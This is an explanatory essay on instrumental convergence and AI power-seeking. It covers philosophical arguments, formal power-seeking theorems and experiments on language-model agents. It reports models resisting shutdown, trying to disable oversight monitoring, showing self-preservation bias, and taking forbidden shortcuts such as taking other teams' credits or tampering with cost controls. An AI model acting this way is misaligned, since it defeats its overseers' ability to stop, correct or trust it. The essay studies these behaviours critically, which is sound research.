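The harder condition is that nothing else the agent values outweighs the means. *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, also by Thorstad, applies this to survival. Staying switched on may help an agent achieve one goal, but the agent may have others, including respect for what people want. If people want to switch it off, resisting could serve its goals as a whole worse than complying. To predict what the agent will do, we need to know its goals, how much weight each has, and how the agent settles conflicts between them. An existential catastrophe would also ruin many of the goals an agent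 might have, so it takes still stronger assumptions to conclude that agents would accept one to survive.

Rory Svarc raised a similar objection to Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, comparing AI systems to nation-states. States want power and often have conflicting goals, but they do not inevitably destroy one another, and they may give some weight to the welfare of people in other states. Cappelen and his co-authors sympathise with the objection, but reply that states also keep the peace by deterring each other, and that people may be unable to deter AI systems much more powerful than themselves.

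They also propose strengthening the argument with more assumptions about the systems' situation. If people constantly replace AI systems with better ones, take the products of their labour and frustrate most of their goals, a desire for survival or power is more likely to end in catastrophe. This gives three probabilities to estimate: that the AI will seek power and self-preservation, that people will treat it very badly, and that catastrophe will follow if both happen. Separating them is useful, but without measurements the estimates would only express how confident someone is.

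### Goals that people did not intend

Thorstad's scruples about bank robbery are reassuring only if AI systems have similar ones. Those who expect dangerous power-seeking usually argue that training will produce *misaligned* systems, whose goals are undesirable from a human point of view. Thorstad discusses three reasons to expect this.

Developers may reward the wrong thing. In one experiment, an agent earned reward for seeing few unwatered tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. A system may also learn a goal that matches the intended one only during training. An agent trained to open chests with keys also learned to seek keys for their own sake, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Finally, developers may fail to detect a bad goal, because AI systems are hard to interpret and a system with such a goal may have a reason to hide it.

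Thorstad accepts that some misalignment will occur, since even a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would count as misaligned. But proponents of the argument have to show that training will produce systems that care far too little about human disempowerment, or that care so much about something else that it outweighs this concern. He thinks no known example of a system learning the wrong goal comes close to this, and notes that many of the examples involve very simple systems.

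Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argued in 2023 that language agents reduce the risk of catastrophe. The older worry was that people would have to express their wishes in a crude formula, such as "cure cancer as quickly as possible". The AI researcher Stuart Russell imagined a system following this instruction by giving everyone tumours to test treatments faster. People can give a language agent its task in ordinary words, and the underlying model has learned a great deal about what people mean and what they consider wrong. Thorstad gave Russell's example to GPT-4o, a model he described as far from the best, and it refused to consider infecting anyone.

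This is a good reply to the fear that AI will misunderstand its instructions, but a weaker one to the fear that AI will understand them and do something else. If Bostrom is right that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, a system could explain why giving people tumours is wrong and still be willing to do it. GPT-4o's answer is only text about an imaginary case, and an agent with tools might act differently. Goldstein himself now sounds less reassured. The reply to Svarc that he wrote with Cappelen and colleagues cites experiments in which advanced models schemed or pretended to share their developers' values.

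### Carlsmith's case for power-seeking

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has given one of the most careful arguments that misaligned AI could take power. Thorstad sets out a version with six premises, which say that by 2070:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that act as agents.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. It will be much harder to build aligned ones than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
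4. Some of the misaligned systems will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
5. This will grow until humanity is fully disempowered.
6. That will be an existential catastrophe.

In Carlsmith's own version, each premise assumes that the earlier ones are true. This makes the fourth premise easier to defend than Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which requires a wide range of intelligent agents to seek power over people. Carlsmith needs only *some* systems to do so, from a group that already has the wrong goals and can make and carry out plans. These systems may lack whatever stops Thorstad from robbing a bank. Competition gives companies a reason to deploy them anyway, and a power-seeking system would have a reason to behave well until it could gain power.

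However, the word "some" makes the fifth premise harder to defend. A few power-seeking systems would have to overcome everyone who opposed them, possibly including other AI systems. Cappelen and colleagues accept that aligned AIs might restrain misaligned ones. But they warn that the aligned systems might be less capable, or that it might be easy for misaligned systems to destroy humanity even with aligned ones around.

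Carlsmith also says that power is useful for achieving objectives "almost by definition". If power just means the ability to achieve one's goals, this is hard to deny, but no experiment could count against it. The greenhouse mechanism also contains statements like this. Scientists define radiative forcing as a change in the Earth's energy balance, so they can't test whether forcing changes the balance, but they can test whether adding CO2 produces a forcing and how large it is. Similarly, we can ask whether a specific thing, such as money, computing time or control over a company, makes a particular system better able to achieve a particular goal.

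The definition also makes it easy to shift from one meaning of power to another. As Thorstad points out, an agent that puts itself in the best position to save the whales is seeking power in this sense. The argument's conclusion, however, is about power over people. To connect the two, Carlsmith needs evidence that controlling people would help the systems achieve their goals, and that the systems would be willing to do it.

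### Which premises people could measure

Experimenters could test these premises without observing the disempowerment of humanity. To measure whether extra resources would help a system, they could give it the same task with moderate and with large resources and compare how often it succeeds. They could test whether the system recognises that extra resources are useful by checking whether its plans include them when nobody has suggested them. To estimate how it weighs extra resources against other things, they could gradually raise the harm involved in using them and record when the system stops.

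It is harder to measure whether the system acts on goals, because people first have to agree on what counts as acting on a goal. One reasonable test is to infer a goal from the system's choices in some situations and see whether that goal predicts its choices in others. Developers could also look for unintended goals by comparing the system's behaviour in unfamiliar situations with the behaviour they meant to train, though a system that hides its goals might pass.

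Measurement can't settle what "promote" and "power" mean, so researchers have to choose definitions before they can compare results. Testing how a system weighs its goals is also hard, because nobody can safely offer it real control over humanity to see whether it accepts. Researchers would have to infer its answer from choices with much less at stake, which may not predict what it would do with more.

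## What the power-seeking theorems establish

An AI system has too many possible goals to check one by one, so researchers have tried to prove which actions would be best for most of them. A power-seeking theorem shows that, under stated assumptions, actions that keep more options open are best for most goals. The proof requires a simplified world, a definition of power and a way of counting goals, which has caused most of the problems.

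### A world made of states

The best-known theorems use a *Markov decision process*, the standard model in reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding it for what it does). The model specifies the states the world can be in, the actions available in each state, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. In a board game, the states are the possible positions and the actions are the legal moves. The probabilities depend only on the present state and the action, not on how the agent reached that state.

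A reward function gives each state a number, and a policy picks an action in each state. If a policy takes the agent through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, its value is

R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …,

where R(s) is the reward for being in state s. The discount rate γ is between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps away is worth 8.1 now. The closer γ is to 1, the more patient the agent. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value.

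Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, used this model to study what optimal policies usually look like when we don't know the reward function. They took power to be the ability to achieve a range of goals, and defined the power of a state s as

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of [V\*(s) − R(s)].

V\*(s) is the value of the best policy starting from s, and the average is over a distribution of reward functions. R(s) is subtracted because the agent is already in s and can't affect that reward. The factor at the front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

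Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent in the shutdown state stays there forever, so its power is the average reward of a single state, 1/2. An agent that can move between two states and stay in either one can pick the larger of two such numbers, which averages 2/3.

This definition can overstate the power of agents that don't know the best policy. Some policy would have you choose the winning lottery numbers, so by this measure you have the power to win the lottery. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues suggest a definition based on the best policy the agent knows. Under that definition, an agent can gain power just by learning how its world works.

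Power also depends on the distribution of reward functions we average over. If we were sure the agent was rewarded only for being shut down, shutdown would be the most powerful state. Turner and colleagues therefore wanted a sense of "most" that did not depend on choosing one distribution.

### Counting by reshuffling

The theorems define "most" by taking a reward function and reassigning its values among the states in every possible way. Roughly, a claim holds for "most" reward functions if, for every starting function, at least as many of the reshuffled versions support the claim as go against it.

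Suppose a patient agent cares only about where it ends up, and has to choose between shutdown and a room. Shutdown has one outcome. In the room, the agent can settle in either of two states, A or B. There are six ways to assign rewards of 5, 3 and 1 to these three outcomes:

| Shutdown | A | B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 1 | Shutdown |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | Shutdown |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | Room |
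| 1 | 5 | 3 | Room |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | Room |
| 1 | 3 | 5 | Room |

The room contains the highest reward in four of the six cases, or two-thirds. Any three different numbers would give the same result, because the highest is equally likely to land on each outcome and two of the three outcomes are in the room. With n outcomes in the room, the fraction is n/(n + 1), or 91% for ten outcomes and 99.9% for a thousand. The agent usually avoids shutdown simply because the highest reward is usually on another outcome.

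One of the paper's main results applies to agents with any degree of patience. Turner and colleagues illustrate it with an agent that can go left into one room or right into another. Each room has two states, but the agent can settle in only one of the states on the left, while it can settle in either on the right. If we match up the states of the two rooms, the agent can do everything on the right that it could do on the left, and more. Turner and colleagues say that the right-hand options contain a copy of the left-hand ones.

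If a reward function makes going left better, swapping the rewards of the matching states makes going right better. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so at least as many must favour right as left. A similar argument shows that the right room usually gives the agent at least as much power. The result about which action is best also requires that the agent have no other way into either room.

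Few environments contain such exact copies. The theorem that Turner and colleagues call their main result needs a looser symmetry, but it applies only to agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited time. For these agents, only the states, or cycles of states, that they can remain in for ever matter. If one set of these long-run outcomes contains a copy of another, and certain conditions rule out overlaps, most reward functions favour ending up in the larger set. Shutdown is a single outcome that the agent can never leave, so most reward functions favour avoiding it when there are several alternatives.

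In Pac-Man, for example, ghosts can kill the player, after which the screen stops changing. Suppose we keep the rules of movement but replace the usual scoring with an arbitrary reward for each screen. A living player can still reach thousands of endings, so most of these reward functions favour staying alive, even though few resemble the game's real scoring.

In this model, the definition of power does not guarantee that seeking it is optimal. Turner and colleagues give a small example in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. The first action is optimal for only a third of randomly drawn reward functions, because it is a detour for the others.

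Turner and colleagues also stated the limits of their results. The proofs assume a finite number of states, an optimal policy, and an agent that always knows which state it is in. In most real tasks, an agent sees only part of its situation, and even policies that do better than people are rarely optimal. Turner and colleagues still expected their main conclusions to carry over. They conjectured, but did not prove, that patient agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of other agents, and they said they did not yet formally understand when seeking power would disempower others.

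### Dreamland

Thorstad proposes replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent could, for example, count sheep. The agent can move freely between these states but can never leave the network.

Suppose Dreamland has ten states and the room still has two. The highest reward is equally likely to fall on any of the twelve, so Dreamland is best in 10 of 12 cases. The method that implied most agents would avoid shutdown now implies that most would choose Dreamland.

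Thorstad thinks Turner and colleagues have two possible replies, each with a problem. They could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then teaching AI systems about Dreamland would be an easy solution to the danger. Or they could say that a sophisticated agent would see how similar the ten states are and value them about equally. Thorstad is very sympathetic to this second reply, but it gives up the kind of counting that made shutdown look unattractive.

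The easy solution may be harder than it seems, since an agent that wanted to count sheep forever might first want to make sure that nobody could unplug its computer. In the model this can't happen, because nothing from outside can interrupt Dreamland.

The second reply raises a more serious problem, which is that the result depends on how we divide the world into states. The theorem is still correct, and under its assumptions most reward functions favour Dreamland. But if the agent gives all ten Dreamland states the same reward, they count as one outcome, and Dreamland is best in only 1 of 3 cases. If the agent distinguishes two kinds of sheep-counting, Dreamland is best in 2 of 4 cases. These answers vary only because we change which differences we expect the agent to care about.

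When the climate scientists Held and Shell divided the water vapour and lapse-rate feedbacks differently, the total was still about 1.3. But dividing Dreamland differently changes the share of cases in which it is best from a third to five-sixths.

A defender of the theorems could argue for counting the outcomes outside shutdown separately. AI developers train systems to do things in the world, so the goals those systems acquire may distinguish between many states of the world but very few states of a switched-off computer. This seems plausible, and would be a good reason to count that way. But it is a claim about the goals that training produces, and we can't tell from symmetry whether it is true. Dreamland shows that we need evidence about goals before we can say which count to use, but it doesn't refute this one.

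### From reshuffled goals to actual agents

Thorstad also objects that we can learn little about what an agent will do by reshuffling its values, because the agent acts on the values it has. He imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. If we swapped the numbers he would rob her, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become someone who would.

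He then adds blackmail at −150 and murder at −500. Of the 24 ways to assign the four values, only six make helping the best option, and the other 18 favour a crime. Yet having more crimes available hardly makes him more likely to commit one. Similarly, if training reliably gives AI systems certain values, it may not matter how many reshufflings of those values favour resisting shutdown.

This objection is convincing when we know something about how an agent got its values. Turner and colleagues accept part of it, noting that some reshuffled reward functions may be more likely than others in practice and that AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function. But they add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Thorstad's confidence that training would give a superintelligence decent values also needs evidence, since his own good upbringing doesn't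 tell us how well a new training method works.

Thorstad's remaining objection is that a tendency to avoid shutdown doesn't explain why an AI system would want to disempower humanity. It helps explain why people couldn't simply switch off a system that already wanted to. Avoiding shutdown might lead to that desire, for example if the system saw no other way to keep running, but this would take a further argument. Thorstad is right about this gap, though a system that resisted shutdown would still be dangerous if it had some other harmful goal.

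### Other theorems and Turner's later view

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares published a power-seeking theorem before Turner and colleagues did. It does not rely on reshuffled rewards, but it requires detailed assumptions about the environment. Their agent allocates resources between separate regions of the world, and fixed rules determine how each region changes and how resources used at one step produce more at the next.

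Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), dropped the assumption that the agent's policy is optimal. Their results cover decision-makers that are *retargetable*, roughly meaning that changing a setting, such as the reward function, can redirect them towards other outcomes. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), describes this as a step from optimal policies to learned ones.

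Turner and colleagues had shown that in the world with two rooms, at least half of the reshuffled rewards favour avoiding shutdown. Turner and Tadepalli raised this lower bound to three-quarters, which equals n/(n + 1) for n = 3, the number of states in the rooms where the agent can settle. The share could be far higher in a world with many more such states. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that perhaps only one in a million reward functions would make it best for Pac-Man to die at once.

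In 2023 Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar considered only goals consistent with the rewards an agent received in training, rather than all reshuffled goals, and assumed that the agent had learned one of these. Under some simplifying assumptions, they proved that such an agent is likely to avoid shutdown when it faces the choice in a new situation. This partly answers Thorstad's objection about reshuffling, but we still need to know how likely each of the remaining goals is, because training rewards alone don't determine what the agent will want in a new situation.

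Turner has since complained online that people cite his results as if they showed that actual trained systems have incentives to seek power, which the results don't show. He stood by the 2022 paper with Tadepalli but wrote of fantasising about retracting the original one.

### Which biases survive random desires

The philosopher Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, tests the instrumental convergence thesis by imagining a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires we know nothing about. He represents her desires by a number for each way the whole world could turn out, including its entire history, and treats those numbers as random. They have to meet three conditions:

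- We expect every possible world to satisfy her equally well.
- For any world, she is as likely to be pleased by a given amount more than this as by the same amount less.
- Learning how much she likes some worlds tells us nothing about how much she likes the others.

Gallow proves that for any two options in a one-off decision, Sia is as likely to prefer the first as the second. With three or more options, some can be more likely than others to be Sia's top choice. In one of his examples, the chances are 38%, 33% and 29%.

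The difference comes from how much each option leaves to chance. Sia values an option by averaging the values she gives to the worlds it might lead to, weighted by their probabilities. An option that leads to one world for certain gets that world's value, which may be very high or very low. If an option could lead to many worlds, the high and low values partly cancel, so its average is usually near the middle. The more certain option is therefore more often the best, and also more often the worst.

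To measure this, Gallow squares the probability of each world, adds the squares and takes the square root. A certain outcome scores 1, a coin toss between two worlds scores 0.71, and an even chance of four worlds scores 0.5. If Sia's desires follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the higher an option scores, the more likely she is to choose it. But this bias is modest. With three options, each has at least a 25% chance of being chosen.

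Gallow finds two more biases in decisions with several stages. Sia tends to preserve her present desires, as Bostrom predicted, and to choose actions that give her more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, greater intelligence, better technology or more resources. Enhancing her own intelligence might even leave more to chance, since she wouldn't know what her cleverer self would choose.

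He also denies that a bias towards having more choices is a bias towards disempowering people. With humanity gone, Sia would have fewer agents to interact with, and perhaps fewer decisions to make. He uses "bias" for anything that makes one of n options more likely than 1 in n, so a bias can be very small.

Gallow posted a draft of *Instrumental Convergence?* (2023) on an online forum, where readers raised several objections. One argued that people worried about AI want to know whether Sia's first step will be to improve her technology or gather resources, while his result about pairs of options only addresses whether she will prefer one complete plan to another.

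In the choice between shutdown and the room, the agent has three complete plans: shut down, go to A, or go to B. Of any two plans, each is better than the other half the time. But two of the three plans begin by entering the room, so entering is the best first step in 2 of 3 cases. Gallow's result about pairs is therefore compatible with a strong tendency to take the same first step.

Gallow agreed that Sia is somewhat biased towards early actions that open up more plans. But he thought that plans for gaining power also tend to leave more to chance, which would make her less likely to choose them. He said he had no idea which bias would be stronger in the reader's example. The reader replied that we could describe a fully predictable world, where the bias against chance disappears. If so, whether Sia seeks power depends on the situation and not just on her desires being random.

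Other readers objected to the third condition on Sia's desires, because similar worlds should usually be valued similarly. Dreamland raised the same problem for Turner. Gallow replied to criticism of his assumptions by saying he had chosen the most natural probability distribution over her desires that he could find, and asked critics which one they would use instead. One reader thought the only non-arbitrary choice was the distribution of goals that actual training produces. That answers Gallow's question well, but nobody can work out that distribution from the definition of an agent. Gallow also concludes that we need careful empirical work on what future AI systems are likely to want, if they want anything at all.

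### When options can be ranked by power

Christian Tarsney defends part of the idea in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* without assuming that goals are sums of rewards over time. His agents face a series of choices and chance events that ends in one of a fixed set of outcomes. Each strategy gives the agent a *lottery*, a probability for each outcome. Roughly, one position is more powerful than another if it offers a wider range of lotteries.

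His agents maximise expected utility, and their goals are random in a weaker sense than Gallow's. He doesn't assume that the values of different outcomes are independent. He assumes that reshuffling the values between outcomes makes a set of goals no more or less likely, that no region of possible goals has zero probability, and that the agent almost certainly prefers some outcomes to others. He then compares four meanings of "wider range":

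| What the stronger position offers | How an agent with random goals chooses |
|---|---|
| All the weaker position's lotteries, plus others | More likely to choose the stronger |
| All those lotteries, with scope to change the probabilities a little in any direction | Chooses the stronger with probability 1 |
| A relabelled copy of those lotteries, plus others | At least as likely to choose the stronger |
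| A relabelled copy, with scope to change the probabilities a little in any direction | More likely to choose the stronger |

The result in the second row doesn't depend on how goals are counted. If an agent can change the probabilities in any direction, it can take its favourite lottery available from the weaker position and move a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. Any agent that prefers some outcomes to others would want to do this.

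Real choices rarely fit this definition exactly, because they nearly always close off some possibilities while opening others, but some may fit it approximately. Tarsney suggests that money, energy or computing power could give an agent this kind of advantage if they helped it do whatever it wanted. Survival usually fits too, since a living agent could normally get the same lottery as a dead one by doing nothing. Under these conditions, an agent would even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach the stronger position.

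A measure of power that could rank any two positions would be more useful, but Tarsney proves that no complete ranking can predict the choices of agents with random goals in this way. Suppose there are four outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. In the other position, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest.

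An agent that is easy to please might value three outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0. In the first position, it can rule out the bad outcome and get an expected utility of 1, compared with 5/6 in the second. An agent that is hard to please might value one outcome at 1 and the other three at 0. It gets only 1/3 in the first position but 1/2 in the second. Reshuffling an agent's values among the outcomes doesn't change how easy it is to please, so reshuffling can't settle which position has more power. To settle that, we need to know which kind of agent is more common.

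The problem becomes smaller for an agent that could get *absolute* power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected-utility maximiser could do better, whatever its goals. Absolute power is unlikely, but Tarsney shows that a position close to it is nearly as attractive. Most expected-utility maximisers would want such a position unless they already had very good prospects or seeking power had very large drawbacks.

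Predictions about power-seeking should therefore be more reliable if future AI systems have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, and much less reliable if those systems have many rivals, as people do now. To know which case applies, we would need to know how capable the systems will be and who could stop them.

Tarsney does not claim that actual AI systems will have random goals, or that one agent's power must come at another's expense. To illustrate the second point, he imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that they would accept any topping one of them suggested, which gives each of them absolute power over the pizza. People have reason to compete for power when they want different things and will not give way.

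He adds that exact probabilities may not matter much for judging the risk, since a 50% chance that the first superintelligence seeks power would be more than enough to worry about. That is true, but someone has to show that the chance is near 50%, and the theorems give such figures only for goals sampled in a particular way.

### Measured inputs and assumed ones

Climate scientists also rely on mathematics in their line-by-line calculations, but the equations don't specify which gases absorb infrared, so the scientists put in absorption values based on laboratory measurements.

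Treating gases the way Turner and colleagues treat goals shows how much this matters. Suppose we know that exactly one of nitrogen, oxygen and CO2 absorbs infrared strongly, but not which one. If we reshuffle their absorption values, CO2 is the strong absorber in only 1 of 3 cases. For "most" sets of values, then, adding CO2 would not warm the planet through the greenhouse effect. The counting is correct, but it is a bad reason to dismiss the greenhouse effect, because Tyndall could put each gas in a tube and measure its absorption.

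The power-seeking theorems are part of a combination rule, since they turn assumptions about an agent's goals and situation into a conclusion about what it should do. Turner and colleagues have valid proofs, but no measured distribution of goals to put into them. Ångström's argument had a similar gap, but in the combination rule, because he had a measured value for absorption and combined it with the wrong model of the atmosphere.

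An assumed distribution can still be useful. If we knew nothing about an agent's goals, treating them all alike might be a reasonable starting point, and the second row of Tarsney's table holds for almost any distribution. But developers choose how to train AI systems and can observe how those systems behave, so we can learn something about their goals. That evidence could make power-seeking look more or less likely than the theorems suggest.

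## Experiments on language-model agents

An agent's *capability* is what it is able to do, and its *propensity* is what it tends to do when it has a choice. An agent might know how to disable a shutdown mechanism but never do so unless told to, while another might keep trying and fail because it doesn't know the right commands. Thorstad's Goal Pursuit is a claim about what agents are likely to do, so an experiment that only establishes capability gives it little support.

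A language model's own tendencies are hard to separate from the effects of its prompt, because the model does nothing until it receives one. In 2024 Apollo Research, a group that evaluates AI systems, gave OpenAI's o1 model a goal, told it that nothing else mattered, and let it discover that its developers wanted something different. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, reports that o1 tried to disable the system monitoring it in about 5% of tests. Without the forceful instruction, the rate was below 1%. Apollo describes these as tests of capability.

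*SchemeArena* (2026) is a set of tests for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that people did not intend. It first tests when agents scheme without encouragement, and then separately tests what helps them succeed when they have guidance.

### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Thorstad considers *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025) the most comprehensive study of shutdown resistance so far. Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI agents, had thirteen leading models work through a list of maths problems, requesting them one at a time. Partway through, a message warned that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. A model could make the request and leave the list unfinished, or interfere with the shutdown and carry on. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it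 answered later problems.

According to Thorstad's account in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the prompt told them to comply with the shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when the prompt added that it should comply even if shutdown interrupted the task. Its rate fell to 2% when the prompt gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

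Chin gives a very different figure for Grok 4, about 90%, under similarly strong wording. The gap may be because the Palisade team varied the instruction's position as well as its wording. Both report that Grok 4 was harder to stop than the OpenAI models.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected a simple explanation: the model can't follow both its instruction to solve the problems and its instruction to accept the shutdown, so it has to guess if nobody says which comes first. They built a similar environment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro through it 1,000 times under each set of conditions. They counted a run as compliant only if the model's next step was the request that would shut it down.

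| Conditions for Gemini 2.5 Pro | Runs with immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No instruction about accepting shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to accept any shutdown | 84% |
| The same, with top priority for shutdown and a reminder of how to comply | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| No instruction, but shutdown comes only after the work is finished | 100% |

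The 7% is partly due to the strict standard, because a model that tried to submit its answers early also counted as failing to comply. The clearer instructions also worked on o3 and o4-mini, in 500 runs each.

The last two rows are evidence against a survival drive, meaning a desire to keep running for its own sake. A model with such a drive should resist shutdown as much after the work as during it, and should resist permanent replacement even more. But the result fits Bostrom's view of survival as a means to other goals fairly well, because continuing to run doesn't help with the maths problems once they are finished.

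The Palisade team replied that they had never claimed to find a survival drive. In the podcast interview *All Compute Is Food*, from The Cognitive Revolution, Ladish attributes the resistance to a strong drive to complete tasks. The team also found that some models still resisted shutdown when it was given top priority.

They added that how hard experimenters searched for a prompt matters, because with enough effort they can find one that produces almost any behaviour and another that removes it. They found shutdown resistance on about their second attempt, but accepted that readers could not know this. Palisade Research now says that behavioural experiments mostly prove that a model can behave a certain way under certain conditions, and reveal less than it would like about when and why.

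Both sides therefore agree on roughly what happened, but people still disagree about whether it supports instrumental convergence. In an online discussion of the reanalysis, one participant argued that the experiment is evidence only for a narrow form of convergence, in which an agent resists shutdown because shutdown would interrupt its current task. The participant distinguished this from a general form, in which training has made the agent protect itself whatever its task.

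A critic replied that the instrumental convergence thesis doesn't require agents to have a lasting wish to survive, because agents with different jobs will all resist shutdown if each works out that it would get in the way of its job.

The critic seems right about the thesis, but the narrow form is easier to control. If a clear instruction outweighs the job, people can add that instruction to every job. The critic doubted that this would work for long, because people can only forbid behaviour they have thought of, and training on longer tasks might strengthen the reasoning that leads to resistance. An experiment with a short list of maths problems can't settle this, since little depends on finishing the list.

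### Suffixes and role swaps

Yufei He and colleagues created a broader test, InstrumentalEval, for *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025). It has 76 written scenarios in which a model might try to avoid shutdown, copy itself, escape monitoring or deceive people.

*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) used these scenarios to test how much a prompt's wording matters. Each scenario had one of two short suffixes. One urged the model to keep itself running and keep its resources until the job was done, and the other told it to be open and accept being overridden. A second model then judged whether each answer proposed or endorsed the worrying behaviour.

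With a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 trained to follow instructions, the rate was 81.69% after the first suffix and 2.82% after the second. The choice of suffix made less difference with a version of the same size without that training, where the rates were 60% and about 25%.

Hoscilowicz reports results only for the two suffixes, so we can't tell from them what the models would do with neither. The results also come from single written answers, in which a model can endorse escaping without having to do it. But the gap is so large that a rate from InstrumentalEval reflects the prompt at least as much as the model.

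Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, tested for self-preservation without asking models about it, because safety training may have taught them to deny it. They gave a model the test scores of two AI systems, one already in use and a slightly better candidate to replace it. The model had to recommend keeping the old system or switching. It did this twice with the same scores, once playing the old system and once playing the candidate.

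Whether an improvement of one percentage point is worth the trouble of switching shouldn't depend on the model's role. The team's *self-preservation rate* is the share of scenarios in which a model recommends keeping the old system when it plays that system, but recommends switching when it plays the candidate.

Across 1,000 scenarios, 13 of the 23 models had a rate above 40%. Rates ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a fast version of Grok 4. Biased models often brought up costs of switching that nobody had mentioned when they played the old system, but dismissed the same costs when they played the candidate. Random answers can't explain the bias, because they would favour the other system in both roles just as often, and that almost never happened.

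It is less clear that the bias has much to do with survival. The candidate isn't in use yet, so it has nothing to preserve, and a model that argues for it may just be taking the side its role suggests. More reasoning also reduced the bias. In the open model gpt-oss-20b, the rate was 69.8% with little reasoning and 37.9% with a lot. Bostrom thought more intelligent agents would be better at recognising instrumental reasons, so if the models were protecting themselves as a means to a goal, more reasoning should, if anything, have increased the rate.

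Researchers at the University of California found that models also act to preserve other models. Their possible explanations include that models imitate a human tendency to protect others, or that they have a general aversion to harming other agents (Fortune, 2026). If either is right, a model could resist a shutdown without treating survival as a means to anything.

### Changing one condition at a time

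In *Evaluating and Understanding Scheming Propensity in LLM Agents* (2026), Mia Hopman and colleagues used more realistic scenarios involving self-preservation, acquiring resources and protecting goals. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) reports that they found little scheming under realistic conditions. But the rates were very sensitive to short additions to the prompt that encouraged the agent to act more independently.

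For this reason, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues designed their experiment to give agents as few hints as possible. They changed one condition at a time and recorded what the agents did, so their experiment comes closer than the others to a part-by-part test of Goal Pursuit.

The researchers built seven tasks of the kind an AI assistant might do at work, using files and command-line tools. Each task has an official way to do the job and a shortcut. In one, a team is about to run out of cloud-computing credits. The agent can scale down the team's services and request an extension, or it can take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In another, a cost-control system is about to stop the training of a machine-learning model. The agent can save the training progress and ask for more time, or it can interfere with the cost controls.

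The prompt describes the job but not the shortcut, which the agent has to discover for itself. A program then checks what the agent changed, so the main result doesn't depend on the agent's own explanation.

Ten models attempted each task three times in each of eight variants, for a total of 1,680 runs. They used the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. The table gives the number of these runs for each variant. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues state the first and last counts directly, and the others follow from the differences and total they report.

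| Variant | Cases out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Baseline: shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| Baseline with monitoring | 6 |
| Baseline with a vague policy on the shortcut | 14 |
| Baseline with success described as critical | 4 |
| Success critical, with existential stakes added | 3 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

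Blocking the official route, so that the agent could finish the job only by breaking the rules, had the largest effect. It raised the share of runs in which the agent took the shortcut from 1.9% to 17.6%. In the other 173 runs with the route blocked, the agent did not take the shortcut, although this normally meant leaving the job unfinished.

The two variants that permit the shortcut differ only in whether it helps with the task. Making it useless reduced the number of cases in which agents took it from 17 to 1, a fall of 7.6 percentage points. This suggests that agents take the shortcut partly because it is useful. If they took it out of carelessness, or because they liked trying out tools, they should have taken the useless one more often than they did. Soden's team made a similar comparison when they switched off the water vapour feedback in a climate model.

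Telling agents that success was critical did not change the number of cases, which stayed at four. With so few cases, a modest effect could easily have gone unnoticed. Still, removing the permitted way to finish the job had a much larger effect than the strong language did.

The overall rate of 5.1% counts 86 cases, but 18 of them come from the two variants that permit the shortcut, so those agents were not disobeying anyone. The rate also varied widely between models. Gemini 3 Flash took the shortcut in 17.3% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7%, and together they accounted for 57 of the 86 cases (66.3%). The other eight models had a combined rate of 2.2%, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took the shortcut.

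Because three of the seven tasks accounted for 73 of the cases, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues resampled the tasks to see how much the results might vary. The gap between the Gemini models and the others was 14.8 points, with a 95% interval from 5.2 to 26.6. The researchers warn against applying this result to Gemini models in general.

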